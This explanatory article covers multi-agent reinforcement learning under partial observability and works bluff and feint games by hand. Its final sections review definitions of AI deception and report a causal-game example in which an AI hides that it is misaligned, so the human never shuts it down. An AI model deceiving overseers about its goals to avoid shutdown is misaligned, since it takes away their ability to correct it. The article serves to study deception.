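# Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability: How Limited Fields of View Can Produce Deceptive Strategies

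## How agents learn when each sees only part of the world

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. Researchers use it to build game-playing systems, coordinate teams of robots and study markets. In most of these settings, each agent can observe only part of the world's current state, a condition called partial observability. A robot's cameras have limited range, a card player cannot see the other players' hands, and a player of a strategy game sees only the ground near friendly units. The part of the world an agent can observe at a given moment is its field of view.

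Limited sight affects how skillfully agents act, and it also creates opportunities for deception. An agent may gain by acting where another cannot see, or by showing the other something misleading. But a blind spot doesn't guarantee that deception will increase an agent's reward, or that agents trained on reward will learn to deceive.

### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards rather than from being shown the correct actions. At each time step, it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, a number that the designer has defined to be high when things go well. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities over its actions, and today it is usually a neural network. A training algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts it so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

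Each agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards from the present step onward. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, interpret this factor in two equivalent ways: γ is the weight on future rewards, or 1 − γ is the chance that the game ends after any given step. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 3.5. With γ at 0.5, it counts for about 0.01. A feint is a visible move that suggests one aim while the agent pursues another. It often reduces reward at first and increases it only later, so a learner with a very low γ has little reason to make one. Honesty affects the return only if the designer writes it into the reward, or if dishonesty happens to lower the return.

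### From one learner to several

When two agents learn in the same environment, an action that once worked for one may later fail because the other has adapted. This problem is called non-stationarity, and it removes most of the guarantees that single-agent methods have. In the textbook's example, two agents learning rock-paper-scissors shift their strategies in response to each other before both settle on playing each move a third of the time.

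The standard model for several agents with separate views is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG). Its parts are easiest to understand through an example, a game in which two agents collect apples on a seven-by-seven grid.

| Part | Symbol | In the grid game |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1, …, n | Two collectors |
| States | S | The squares on which both collectors and the apple stand |
| Actions | Aᵢ, one set per agent | Step in one of four directions, pick up, wait |
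| Transition function | T(s, a, s′) | The probability that state s becomes s′ when the agents together do a |
| Observation function | Oᵢ, one per agent | What each collector sees in each state |
| Reward function | Rᵢ, one per agent | 1 point to whoever picks up the apple |
| Discount factor | γ | How much later apples count |
| Starting distribution | μ | Where everything stands at the outset |

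The game draws a first state from μ. Each agent then receives its own observation, and its policy picks an action based on everything that agent has observed so far. The actions take effect together, the transition function yields the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. These steps then repeat from the new state. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), a recent study of how cooperation arises, uses this model and lets each policy use the agent's own past observations, actions and rewards. Albrecht and colleagues give every agent a separate observation function, while Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a single joint one, which can also represent errors that affect several agents at once, such as when the same fog obscures two cameras' views.

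If every agent receives the same reward, the POSG becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which has a best joint policy, at least in principle. When agents have separate rewards, the only solutions are equilibria, which are sets of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A game may have many equilibria, some of them bad for every agent.

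Even the shared-reward case is very hard to solve exactly. Amato (2024) explains why in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by counting policies. A policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have had. With two possible actions and two possible observations, a three-step game has seven such sequences, so each agent has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies and a pair of agents has 16,384 combinations. At five steps, each agent has about two billion policies. Learning algorithms sample this space and improve the policies they find, which is why the trained behaviour can surprise the people who set up the training.

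### Writing a field of view as a function

The observation function defines what each agent can and cannot see. Suppose that each collector in the grid game knows its own coordinates and sees the squares within k steps horizontally and k steps vertically. Its field of view is then a square window with sides of 2k + 1, centred on the agent, and the observation function assigns probability 1 to the true contents of that window and 0 to every other reading. To model noisy sight, the designer spreads the probability over several possible readings. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) write the function as O(s, i), player i's view of state s, and give their agents a window of 15 by 15 squares.

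When k = 1, the first collector sees 9 of the 49 squares from the middle of the board. If it sees nothing there but itself, the other collector may be on any of 40 squares and the apple on any of the remaining 39, so 1,560 different states produce the same observation. A policy based only on the current observation has to treat all of them alike. The observation also stays the same whatever the other collector does within those 40 squares.

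### What a limited view can hide

An agent may be unable to see part of the physical state, as with the unseen apple. It may also see the whole state but not the other agents' actions. Albrecht and colleagues give two examples. In robot football, a robot may see the whole pitch but has to infer from the ball's path that two opponents meant to pass. In a market, all traders can see the price but not who bought.

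Agents' roles and goals can also be hidden. Game theorists model this with a method from John Harsanyi, in which chance assigns each player a type at the start, the type becomes part of the state, and each player observes only its own type. Garrido-Merchán points out that reinforcement learning researchers do the same when they include an unknown parameter in the hidden state. Secret team membership therefore needs no new mathematics, because it is another component of the state that some agents' observation functions leave out. Hidden goals are the norm in this field, since learning agents typically start without knowing anyone's reward function, including their own.

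The hardest thing for an agent to reason about is what the other agents have seen. When both collectors have windows of the same size, either both see each other or neither does. But seeing the other collector doesn't tell an agent whether it passed the apple three steps ago. When the windows differ in size, one collector can see the other without being seen. If one has k = 2 and the other has k = 1, this happens when they are two squares apart. The result is an information asymmetry, a difference in what two agents know, which one of them may be able to exploit.

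### Memory and belief

An agent that saw an apple on its left and then walked on can go back for it only if it keeps some record of what it saw. Amato warns that policies that use only the current observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. The usual remedy is a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary with each new observation.

How much this matters in practice varies a good deal. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios from popular cooperative benchmarks and found a statistically significant gain from memory in only 16. They also tested whether adding one agent's history to a teammate's own history improved predictions of the teammate's action. The two tests often gave different results. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked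 that deliberately hides information from teammates, memory brought no significant gain in any of 11 layouts, but one agent's private history helped predict the other's action in 9 of them. These results reflect only what two common algorithms learned, so a game might reward memory even where the agents gained nothing from it. In the card game Hanabi, for instance, the algorithms failed to make good use of memory. The results still matter for research on deception, because a game can hide many squares without hiding anything important. If agents never mislead one another in such a game, that is little evidence that they wouldn't do so when the hidden information mattered.

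The ideal form of memory is a belief: a probability for each state the world might be in. Garrido-Merchán gives a small example. An object lies in one of two rooms, left or right, and does not move. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. A sensor names the correct room 85 per cent of the time, and it now reads "left". Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of that reading if the object were there, and then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

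0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second "left" raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. A "right" after that would bring it back to 0.85. If the object could move, the agent would first update its probabilities using the transition function, then account for the new reading. A single agent can keep just these two probabilities and discard the readings without losing anything.

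When two agents act together, one agent can predict what happens next only by predicting what the other will do, which depends on observations the first never received. It therefore needs a joint belief about the world and the other agent's history. It must also consider what the other agent believes about the first one's history, and so on without a natural end. Garrido-Merchán illustrates the practical effect with two rescuers who must each choose one of two doors, with a victim behind one. Each has a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. Together they score 10 if both choose correctly, −10 if both choose wrongly, and a penalty if they choose different doors. With a penalty of −2, following the signals scores 5.36 on average. With a penalty of −20, it scores −0.4, so the rescuers do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same agreed door, which scores 0 on average.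 The signals are equally accurate in both cases, but the larger penalty makes it more harmful not to know what the partner saw.

The sensor's figure of 0.85 is fixed, but when the evidence is another agent's behaviour, the corresponding figure depends on that agent's policy, which training can change.

Few trained agents compute beliefs explicitly. The exact calculation requires the transition and observation functions, which learners normally lack, and it takes too much computation for all but small problems. A recurrent network instead learns an approximation, shaped by whatever raised the return during training.

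### How training is organised

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself as opponents or partners, and the copies learn as it learns. Some researchers also use the term for any training in which all agents run the same algorithm. A backgammon program reached champion level through self-play in the 1990s. The method is appealing because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, and the learner finds weaknesses in its own play and learns to remove them.

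The drawback of self-play is again that the opponent keeps changing as it learns. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) addresses this by saving past versions of the policy and drawing one as a fixed opponent for each episode. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game with concealed hands, training against the current policy worked slightly better than training against saved versions. However, the training budget was limited, and the paper says a more varied pool of opponents might produce more robust play in longer runs.

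Self-play can also produce signals that only agents trained together understand. Suppose two agents score a point whenever they send the same symbol. One training run may settle on "always 0" and another on "always 1". Both pairs earn full marks, but as Garrido-Merchán notes, an agent from one run earns nothing when paired with an agent from the other.

The designer must also choose how much information the training algorithm may use. In a simulator the designer can see everything, and ignoring that information would be wasteful. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses all agents' information during training but gives each policy only its own observations when it acts. A common version trains a policy network and a critic network. The critic, which may see what every agent has observed, estimates how well things are going, and the algorithm uses these estimates to adjust each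 policy. The designer discards the critic after training. The alternatives are to share information at both stages, which makes the group close to a single agent, or at neither, so that each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of its environment. Amato regards the mixed arrangement as the most common of the three and the most natural fit for cooperative problems, though it can also be used in competitive ones. Under this arrangement, an agent with a limited field of view may act on a policy that the training algorithm shaped using information from outside that view.

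### When misleading someone is worth anything

Any reason an agent has to mislead comes from how the agents' rewards relate to one another, not from anything described so far. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) sets out the usual division into cooperative, adversarial and mixed-motive games.

In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. A teammate's mistake therefore hurts every agent equally, and misleading a teammate helps only in the unusual case where the false belief leads to a better joint action than the truth would have. Adversarial games are often zero-sum, meaning that the agents' rewards always add up to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent gains whatever the other loses, so an agent benefits from any false belief that makes its opponent choose worse, provided it gains more reward from the deception than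 it gives up to create it.

Mixed-motive games lie between these, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict, so whether a player gains by misleading the others depends on the details of the game. In Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues use, five players earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a separate aquifer. Every player benefits from a clean aquifer but does better if somebody else cleans it. A player in such a game has reason to keep the others productive and some reason to let them overestimate its own contribution. Too much of this deception would stop the apples growing for everyone, including the deceiver.

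Researchers disagree about how much a learned strategy must involve to count as deception. A working definition is that deception means causing another agent to hold a false belief, or to act as if it did, because this serves the deceiver's objective. The definition includes "or to act as if it did" because a recurrent network does not store a list of probabilities that can be read off, and often the only sign of a false belief is what the agent does next.

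## Why a blind spot can make misleading behaviour pay

A blind spot is worth exploiting only if the observer's best response to it leaves the deceiver better off. Two illustrative games, small enough to solve by hand, show exactly when this happens. In the first, a player bluffs about a card the opponent cannot see, and in the second, an attacker whose path is partly hidden makes a feint. Both are far simpler than the games researchers train agents on.

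### A bluff with one hidden card

Two players each put one chip, the ante, into a pot. Player 1 draws a strong card or a weak card with equal chance. Player 2 holds a card that ranks between them and cannot see which one player 1 has. Player 1 may check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins the pot. Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* analyses this game under the name Basic Endgame and gives real stud poker hands that come close to it.

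Betting the strong card is never worse than checking it, so player 1 always bets it. The remaining choices are whether player 1 bluffs by also betting the weak card, and whether player 2 calls. Player 1's average gain per deal, in chips, is as follows.

| | Player 2 folds to every bet | Player 2 calls every bet |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 never bluffs | 0 | 1/2 |
| Player 1 always bluffs | 1 | 0 |

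No cell of this table is stable. If player 1 never bluffs, player 2 should fold. But if player 2 always folds, player 1 should bluff every time, and then player 2 should call every time. Once player 2 always calls, player 1 should stop bluffing, and the cycle starts again. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise.

To find it, let p be the probability that player 1 bets a weak card. Strong cards then make up a share 1/(1 + p) of all bets. Folding costs player 2 one chip. Calling loses two chips against a strong card and wins two against a weak one, for an average of (2p − 2)/(1 + p). The two options are equally good when

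(2p − 2)/(1 + p) = −1, which gives p = 1/3.

Player 2 does better to fold every time if player 1 bluffs less often than that, and to call every time if player 1 bluffs more often.

Now let q be the probability that player 2 calls. A bluff wins one chip when player 2 folds and loses two when player 2 calls, so it earns 1 − 3q chips on average. Checking the weak card loses one chip, so the two options are equal when q = 2/3. Both steps use what Ferguson and Ferguson call the Indifference Principle: when an opponent is mixing between options, a player chooses probabilities that make those options equally good for the opponent.

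At these probabilities the weak card loses one chip on average, and the strong card earns 1 + q = 5/3. Player 1 therefore gains (5/3 − 1)/2 = 1/3 of a chip per deal. If player 2 could see the card, player 2 would fold to the strong card and call any bet on the weak one, so player 1 would win one chip half the time, lose one the other half, and gain nothing overall. A player 1 who never bluffs also gains nothing, even though the card is hidden, so player 1 benefits from the blind spot only by sometimes bluffing.

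Bluffing is profitable because player 2 can no longer fold to every bet, which raises the strong card's earnings from 1 chip to 5/3. MindLounge's *Bluffing, Risk and Incomplete Information* (2026), an introduction for players, points out that a bluff itself loses one chip on average, exactly what an honest check loses. An experimenter who compared an agent's earnings from betting weak cards with its earnings from checking them would therefore find no difference. To see the benefit, the experimenter would have to compare the agent's policy with one that never bluffs.

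### Why hidden information calls for randomised play

In the card game, the value of betting with the weak card depends on how often player 1 would do it. If player 1 bluffs less than a third of the time, a well-informed opponent folds and the bet is worth +1. If player 1 bluffs more often, the opponent calls and the bet is worth −2. Player 1 therefore can't judge the bet just by the position it leads to, as a chess player can judge a move.

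Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe this as the general difficulty with hidden information. The value of a decision depends on what the players would have done in other circumstances, because that determines what an observer can infer. Their program Ataraxos plays Stratego, a board game in which each side conceals its pieces from the other. It beat the game's most decorated human player with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. They note that strong play in Stratego involves so much randomisation that competent players beat top players more often than they would in chess.

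A player can sometimes be unpredictable without choosing moves at random. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern modelled bluffing with hands that can take many values. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* summarises the equilibrium: the first player bets high and low hands and checks the ones in between. The bets on low hands are bluffs, and the player makes them every time. The randomness comes from the deal, because the opponent cannot tell a low hand from a high one. Low hands make better bluffs than middling ones because a middling hand might win if both players showed their cards. Norman also found that this equilibrium disappears once the first player can choose among many bet sizes. In Norman's modified solution, the player bluffs at random with low hands.

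Hidden information doesn't always make bluffing worthwhile. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn worked out every optimal strategy for a game in which each player gets one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3, and the ante and the bet are one chip each. If the first player passes, the second player should bluff with the 1 a third of the time. The first player can bluff with the 1 at any rate from zero to a third, as long as they open with a bet on the 3 three times as often. The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per deal, which Kuhn attributes to having to act first.

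Bluffing disappears from Kuhn's game if the bet rises to twice the ante. At those stakes the first player passes with every card, so a second player holding the 1 is equally likely to face the 2 or the 3. A bluff always loses the ante plus the bet against the 3 and wins at most the ante against the 2, so on average it loses at least half the bet. Passing loses only the ante, so a bluff cannot help once the bet reaches twice the ante.

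In the one-card game, raising the bet has the opposite effect. With a bet of two chips instead of one, Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas give a bluffing rate of one half and a gain of half a chip for player 1. Player 2 never knows who is ahead in this game, whereas the first player in Kuhn's game sometimes holds the 3 and knows that it must win. The chance that the observer already knows the truth limits how much a deceiver can profitably risk.

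### A feint that the defender may see through

A limited field of view creates that kind of chance directly. Suppose an attacker has a private target, left or right with equal probability, and takes two steps to reach it. The defender always sees the first step and sees the second with probability v. The attacker can head straight for its target, or it can feint by first stepping towards the other one, which subtracts c from its reward. The second step reveals the target, so a defender that sees it always intercepts the attacker. Otherwise, the defender must choose which side to guard based on the first step alone. If the attacker reaches an unguarded target, it gains 1 and the defender loses 1. If not, the attack gains nothing.

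Let g be the probability that the defender, having missed the second step, guards the side to which the first one pointed. The attacker's average rewards are then

- for a straight attack, (1 − v)(1 − g);
- for a feint, (1 − v)g − c.

If the attacker feinted less than half the time, its first step would usually point to the real target, and the defender would always guard that side. A straight attack would then have a payoff of 0 and a feint a payoff of 1 − v − c, so the attacker would want to feint every time as long as v is below 1 − c. If the attacker feinted more than half the time, the defender would always guard the opposite side, and the attacker would do better to go straight. In equilibrium, the attacker therefore feints exactly half the time.

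An attacker that mixes in this way must earn the same from both options. Setting the two rewards equal gives g = 1/2 + c/(2(1 − v)), and putting this into either of them gives the attacker's value:

(1 − v − c)/2.

When v is above 1 − c, a feint loses the attacker more than it gains, even against a defender that always falls for it. The attacker therefore stops feinting, the defender guards the side the first step indicates, and the attack is worth nothing. With c = 0.2, a feint against a defender that always falls for it breaks even at v = 0.8.

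| Chance v that the defender sees the second step | Share of attacks that start with a feint | How often a defender that missed the second step guards the indicated side | Attacker's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 62.5% | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 67% | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 75% | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 83% | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Better sight steadily reduces the attacker's reward, but feints stay just as frequent until they stop altogether. The same happens in the card game if player 2 sees the hidden card with probability v. Player 1 bluffs with a third of weak cards for any v below 2/3 and never bluffs above it. As v rises from 0 to 2/3, player 1's gain falls linearly from 1/3 to 0. A researcher who counted only deceptive moves could therefore widen an observer's view considerably and see no effect.

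The attacker would do better by hiding completely than by feinting, but it can't hide completely when the defender sees its first step. If the defender could not see that step either, the attacker would go straight to its target. A defender that missed the second step would then guess wrong half the time, so the attack would be worth (1 − v)/2, which is c/2 more than in the feint game. This would be concealment, because the defender would stay uncertain without seeing anything misleading.

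In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) study a richer version in which an attacker divides its forces between two places and the defender gets a noisy signal of which place is receiving more. If the signal is only weakly informative, the attacker always sends a small diversion and keeps most of its force for the real target. If the signal is strongly informative, a small diversion does little, and always using a large one would also fail, because the defender would learn that the place that seems to be receiving more force is the diversion. The attacker therefore randomises between committing everything to the real target and putting more than half of its force into the diversion.

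One of Hendricks and McAfee's results seems to contradict the table. When signals are already strongly informative, making them more informative helps the attacker, because producing a false signal then takes fewer resources. The results differ because a higher v in the two-step game gives the defender a better view of the real move, while a sharper signal in Hendricks and McAfee's model also makes the decoy more convincing. A wider view protects an observer only if it includes something the deceiver cannot easily fake.

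### What the observer believes in equilibrium

Player 2 in the card game is fooled less than the word "bluff" suggests. At equilibrium, player 1 bets on two thirds of deals and holds a strong card for three quarters of those bets. If player 2 knows player 1's policy and applies Bayes' rule, it believes after every bet that the card is strong with probability 3/4, which is correct over many deals. After a check, player 2 knows that the card is weak. Weighted by how often player 1 bets and checks, these beliefs average to the starting probability of a strong card: 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2.

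An observer can be right on average and still be misled in a particular case. When player 1 bluffs, player 2's belief in a strong card rises from 1/2 to 3/4, although the card is weak. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, counts a message or action as deceptive if another available one would have left the observer's belief closer to the truth. A bluff meets this test because a check would have revealed the weak card. Sobel also notes that a rational observer can know this will sometimes happen and still have no better response.

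The feint has an even weaker effect on belief. Half of all attacks start with one, so the first step carries no information and the defender's probability for each side stays at 1/2. Hendricks and McAfee also find that the signal leaves a risk-neutral defender's belief unchanged, yet the defender must still respond to it. In the two-step game with v = 0.4, a defender that misses the second step guards the indicated side two times in three, as if it believed the signal, even though it considers both sides equally likely. If it ignored the first step, a feint would gain the attacker nothing, so the attacker would always go straight and the first step would become worth following.

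*Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, by the economists Noor and Payró (2026), models both concealment and a false sense of security. A prey animal listens to a forest that may contain a predator. Each step the predator takes makes a sound that the prey cannot distinguish from the forest's natural noise, and the predator loses nothing by stepping when there is already natural noise. If the prey starts out with little suspicion, there can be an equilibrium in which the predator steps only at those moments and leaves no trace. If the prey starts out suspicious, equilibrium requires the predator to step during some silences too. The prey then expects a dangerous forest to be loud, so a silence makes it relax.

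Suppose, for illustration, that nature is noisy half the time, that a predator takes an audible step in 80 per cent of the periods when nature is silent, and that the prey starts with a probability of 0.5 that a predator is there. A period then passes in silence with probability 0.5 in a safe forest and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in a dangerous one. After one silence, the prey's probability of danger drops to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. That belief is far too low if a predator is there, but it is correct on average, because one in six of the forests that fall silent is dangerous.

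None of this makes the observer wrong on average. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, considers this a failing of equilibrium theory, since people do fall for false messages from their enemies. Crawford's main example is the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies built a dummy army in south-east England to suggest a landing at Calais, then landed in Normandy. Nineteen German divisions were still waiting near Calais after the landings, according to Hendricks and McAfee. In equilibrium, an opponent with directly opposed interests ignores any message that takes no resources to send. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) therefore allows for players who reason imperfectly about their opponents. In some cases, rational players exploit these players without being fooled themselves.

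In both small games, such an error raises the deceiver's payoff. Suppose player 2 wrongly believes that player 1 never bluffs, and so folds to every bet. Player 1 can then bet every card and win one chip per deal, three times the equilibrium gain. After each bet, player 2 is certain that the card is strong, but it is strong only half the time. In the feint game, a defender that believes the attacker never feints always guards the indicated side. An attacker that always feints then earns 1 − v − c, double its equilibrium value.

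An overly suspicious player also has a mistaken model, which a deceiver can exploit by signalling truthfully. Crawford retells an episode from the novel *Three Kingdoms* in which a general lights campfires on the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and is caught. The corresponding error in the feint game is to expect a feint every time, which lets the attacker go straight to its target and earn 1 − v.

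Agents that learn together are prone to such errors because each adapts to how the others used to behave. If player 1 has just begun to bluff, a player 2 trained against its honest play will keep folding for a while. Agents can therefore hold systematically false beliefs for periods during training, even if training ends at an equilibrium without them. An agent whose policy is fixed after training can't correct such errors by further learning when it meets an unfamiliar opponent.

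### Why shared rewards remove the motive

These calculations all assume that one player gains from the other's mistake. Suppose instead that the two agents in the feint game share a reward of 1 when the second agent reaches the first one's target. The second agent goes where the first step points unless it sees the second step. Walking straight to the target earns the pair 1. A feint earns them v − c, because the second agent reaches the right place only when it sees the second step. With v = 0.4 and c = 0.2, a feint reduces the shared reward from 1 to 0.2.

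Sobel proves a general version for communication games in which both players have the same payoffs. In equilibrium, the sender never sends a message that leaves the receiver worse off than another available message would, because the sender would be worse off too. The result allows messages that distort the receiver's belief, but only where the distortion does not affect the reward. It also allows odd conventions. For example, two partners might both understand that the first step always points away from the target. An outsider might mistake that step for a feint, but it would not deceive the partner.

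The motive to mislead can disappear even when the agents' interests only partly coincide. If the attacker in the original feint game also loses a fraction w of whatever the defender loses, reaching an unguarded target is worth 1 − w to it instead of 1, and feinting is worthwhile only if (1 − v)(1 − w) is greater than c. With c = 0.2 and w = 0.5, feints stop once v passes 0.6 instead of 0.8. With w = 0.8 or more, feinting is never worthwhile, even if the defender never sees the second step. But if misleading the defender carried no penalty, the attacker would still have some reason to do it at any w below 1, as long as the defender sometimes missed the second step.

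## When a learned strategy counts as deceptive

Suppose a robot is heading for the right-hand door of two. A guard watches through a camera that covers only the near half of the room, and must then block one door. The robot walks left while it is on camera, then turns right. The guard initially considers both doors equally likely, but in earlier runs 80 per cent of the robots that walked left on camera went on to the left-hand door. The guard therefore lowers its probability for the right-hand door from 0.5 to 0.2 and blocks the left. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching an unblocked door, minus 0.2 for the detour, for a total of 0.8. If the robot had walked straight to the right-hand door, the guard would have blocked that door and the robot would have got nothing.

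Most people would call this deception. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether close variants also count, because their definitions differ on whether a deceiver must intend to mislead and on what counts as a false belief.

### Misleading signals that benefit the sender

In the traditional philosophical definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that this excludes much of the deception found in animals, since a firefly that imitates another species has no intentions about what its prey believes. They defend a broader view, credited to the philosopher Brian Skyrms and several biologists, that a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from misleading it. Requiring a benefit rules out accidents, as requiring intent did in the older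 definition. If misleading the receiver benefits the sender, something reinforces the signal and explains why the sender keeps sending it. In reinforcement learning this reinforcement is literal, since training makes the walk to the left more likely because it earned 0.8 and the straight walk earned nothing.

Definitions differ on exactly when a signal misleads. Under Skyrms's formal definition, a signal misleads if it raises the probability of a false state. Suppose the example also has a middle door, and the robot takes a path that rules out the left-hand door but fits the other two equally well. The guard's probability for the middle door rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the path misleads by Skyrms's test. Fallis and Lewis disagree, because the guard has learned something true. For them, a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, and this path merely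 withholds information. The path would, however, count as deceptive under Sobel's test, which compares an action with the alternatives, because walking straight to the right-hand door would have left the guard closer to the truth.

Judging whether a signal benefits the sender also requires a baseline. Skyrms uses the payoff the sender would get if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis construct a game in which the sender gets 4 from a misleading signal, 12 from an uninformative one and 0 if the receiver knows the truth. The misleading signal is beneficial by Skyrms's baseline, but selection makes it rarer because it earns less than the sender's average of 4.5 in that situation. Half-trained policies contain many moves like this, and a researcher who stops training early could mistake one for a strategy.

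*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adapts the functional view to AI systems. Its definition requires that the receiver's action benefits the signaller, at least potentially, that the action is rational given the receiver's belief, and that this belief differs from the signaller's own. Oddly, the last condition means that a robot with a faulty map could deceive a guard into a belief that happens to be true. The survey distinguishes strategy from error by whether the signal becomes more likely as its benefit grows, recurs in similar situations and changes what the receiver does. At equilibrium, however, a signal's frequency may not rise with its benefit. In the two-step feint game, the attacker feints half the time whether the feint is worth 0.40 or 0.05.

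Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, drop the requirement of a direct benefit and require instead that the behaviour have the function of causing misinformation. On that view, a robot whose training reinforced the leftward walk because it misled guards would still be deceiving even when walking left brought it no benefit.

### Belief and intention in causal games

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. It uses causal games, diagrams that show what each variable affects and what each agent observes. In the main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned with a human's preferences, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help, and the human then chooses whether to shut it down. The AI gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down.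 It also gains or loses 1 depending on whether helping suits its type. In the equilibrium the paper studies, both types help and the human never shuts the AI down.

The AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its type because its behaviour affects the human's decision only when the human cannot see the type, and because a human who could see it would decide differently, shutting down every unaligned AI. The same conditions hold for the robot's walk, since a guard that could see the robot's target would block the right-hand door whatever the robot did on camera. So nobody has an incentive to deceive an agent about a variable that the agent observes.

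This definition is very broad. It covers an AI that is rewarded only for accurate predictions and reports a diamond's location in coordinates the human can't interpret, even though the AI gains nothing from the human's ignorance. It also covers an AI that blocks an intelligence report it has never read. The paper treats this breadth as both a strength and a weakness and proposes adding intention to the definition.

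*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward and three co-authors, 2023) defines deception, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. T believes a proposition, in this definition, if T acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently on observing the proposition to be false. The guard believes in this sense that the robot is heading left, because it blocks the left-hand door and would have blocked the other one if it had seen the robot's target.

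An agent can act on a false belief even when its probabilities have not changed, as an example in Sahbane and colleagues shows. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It defends or retreats, and a target that sees this decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 if the target does not attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which for a weak signaller is to retreat. In equilibrium both types defend, and the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating honestly. The target treats every defender as strong, so in the behavioural sense it has a false belief about the weak ones. But it assigns probability 0.9 to the signaller being strong both before and after seeing it defend, so by the accuracy test of Fallis and Lewis it has not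 been misled.

Fallis and Lewis accept this sort of result. Female fireflies of one species imitate the mating flash of another and eat the males that respond. When the imitation was new, it made males too confident of finding a mate. At equilibrium, a male that sees the flash can rule out only the possibility that no female of either species is there, so Fallis and Lewis conclude that the flash no longer deceives. On their account, the same move in self-play, where observers keep adapting, could be deceptive early in training but not later. The working definition used so far agrees instead with the causal-game account, because it includes a clause about acting as if a false belief were true.

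### The objection about intent

Nothing in a reinforcement learning update refers to the guard's beliefs, so calling the learned strategy deceptive seems to read a human motive into reward maximisation. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this worry in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, citing Murray Shanahan's warning against describing AI systems with words such as "believes" and "intends". They reply by defining intention in terms of how behaviour would change. An agent intends an outcome if a different action, once guaranteed to produce the same outcome, would be just as good for the agent.

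For the robot, the outcome is that the guard blocks the left-hand door. If the guard were certain to do that whatever it saw, walking straight to the right-hand door would earn 1, compared with 0.8 for the detour. A robot that adapts to this change stops walking left, so it had been walking left to move the guard. A cleaning robot that goes left to recharge misleads the guard just as badly, but unintentionally. Its reward doesn't depend on the guard, so it keeps going left after the change.

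An agent may have several reasons for the same action. Suppose the charger also adds 0.5 to the first robot's reward, so that the detour earns 1.3. If only the guard's choice is guaranteed whichever route the robot takes, the straight walk earns 1. If only the charge is guaranteed, the straight walk earns 0.5, because the guard blocks the right-hand door. The robot still takes the detour in both cases. If both are guaranteed, the straight walk earns 1.5 and the robot walks straight. The full definition in the 2024 paper therefore counts both outcomes as intended, but an experimenter who fixed only the guard's choice would wrongly conclude that the robot was not deceptive.

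Ward and colleagues apply the idea to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters put a coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when a coin was put in front of it.

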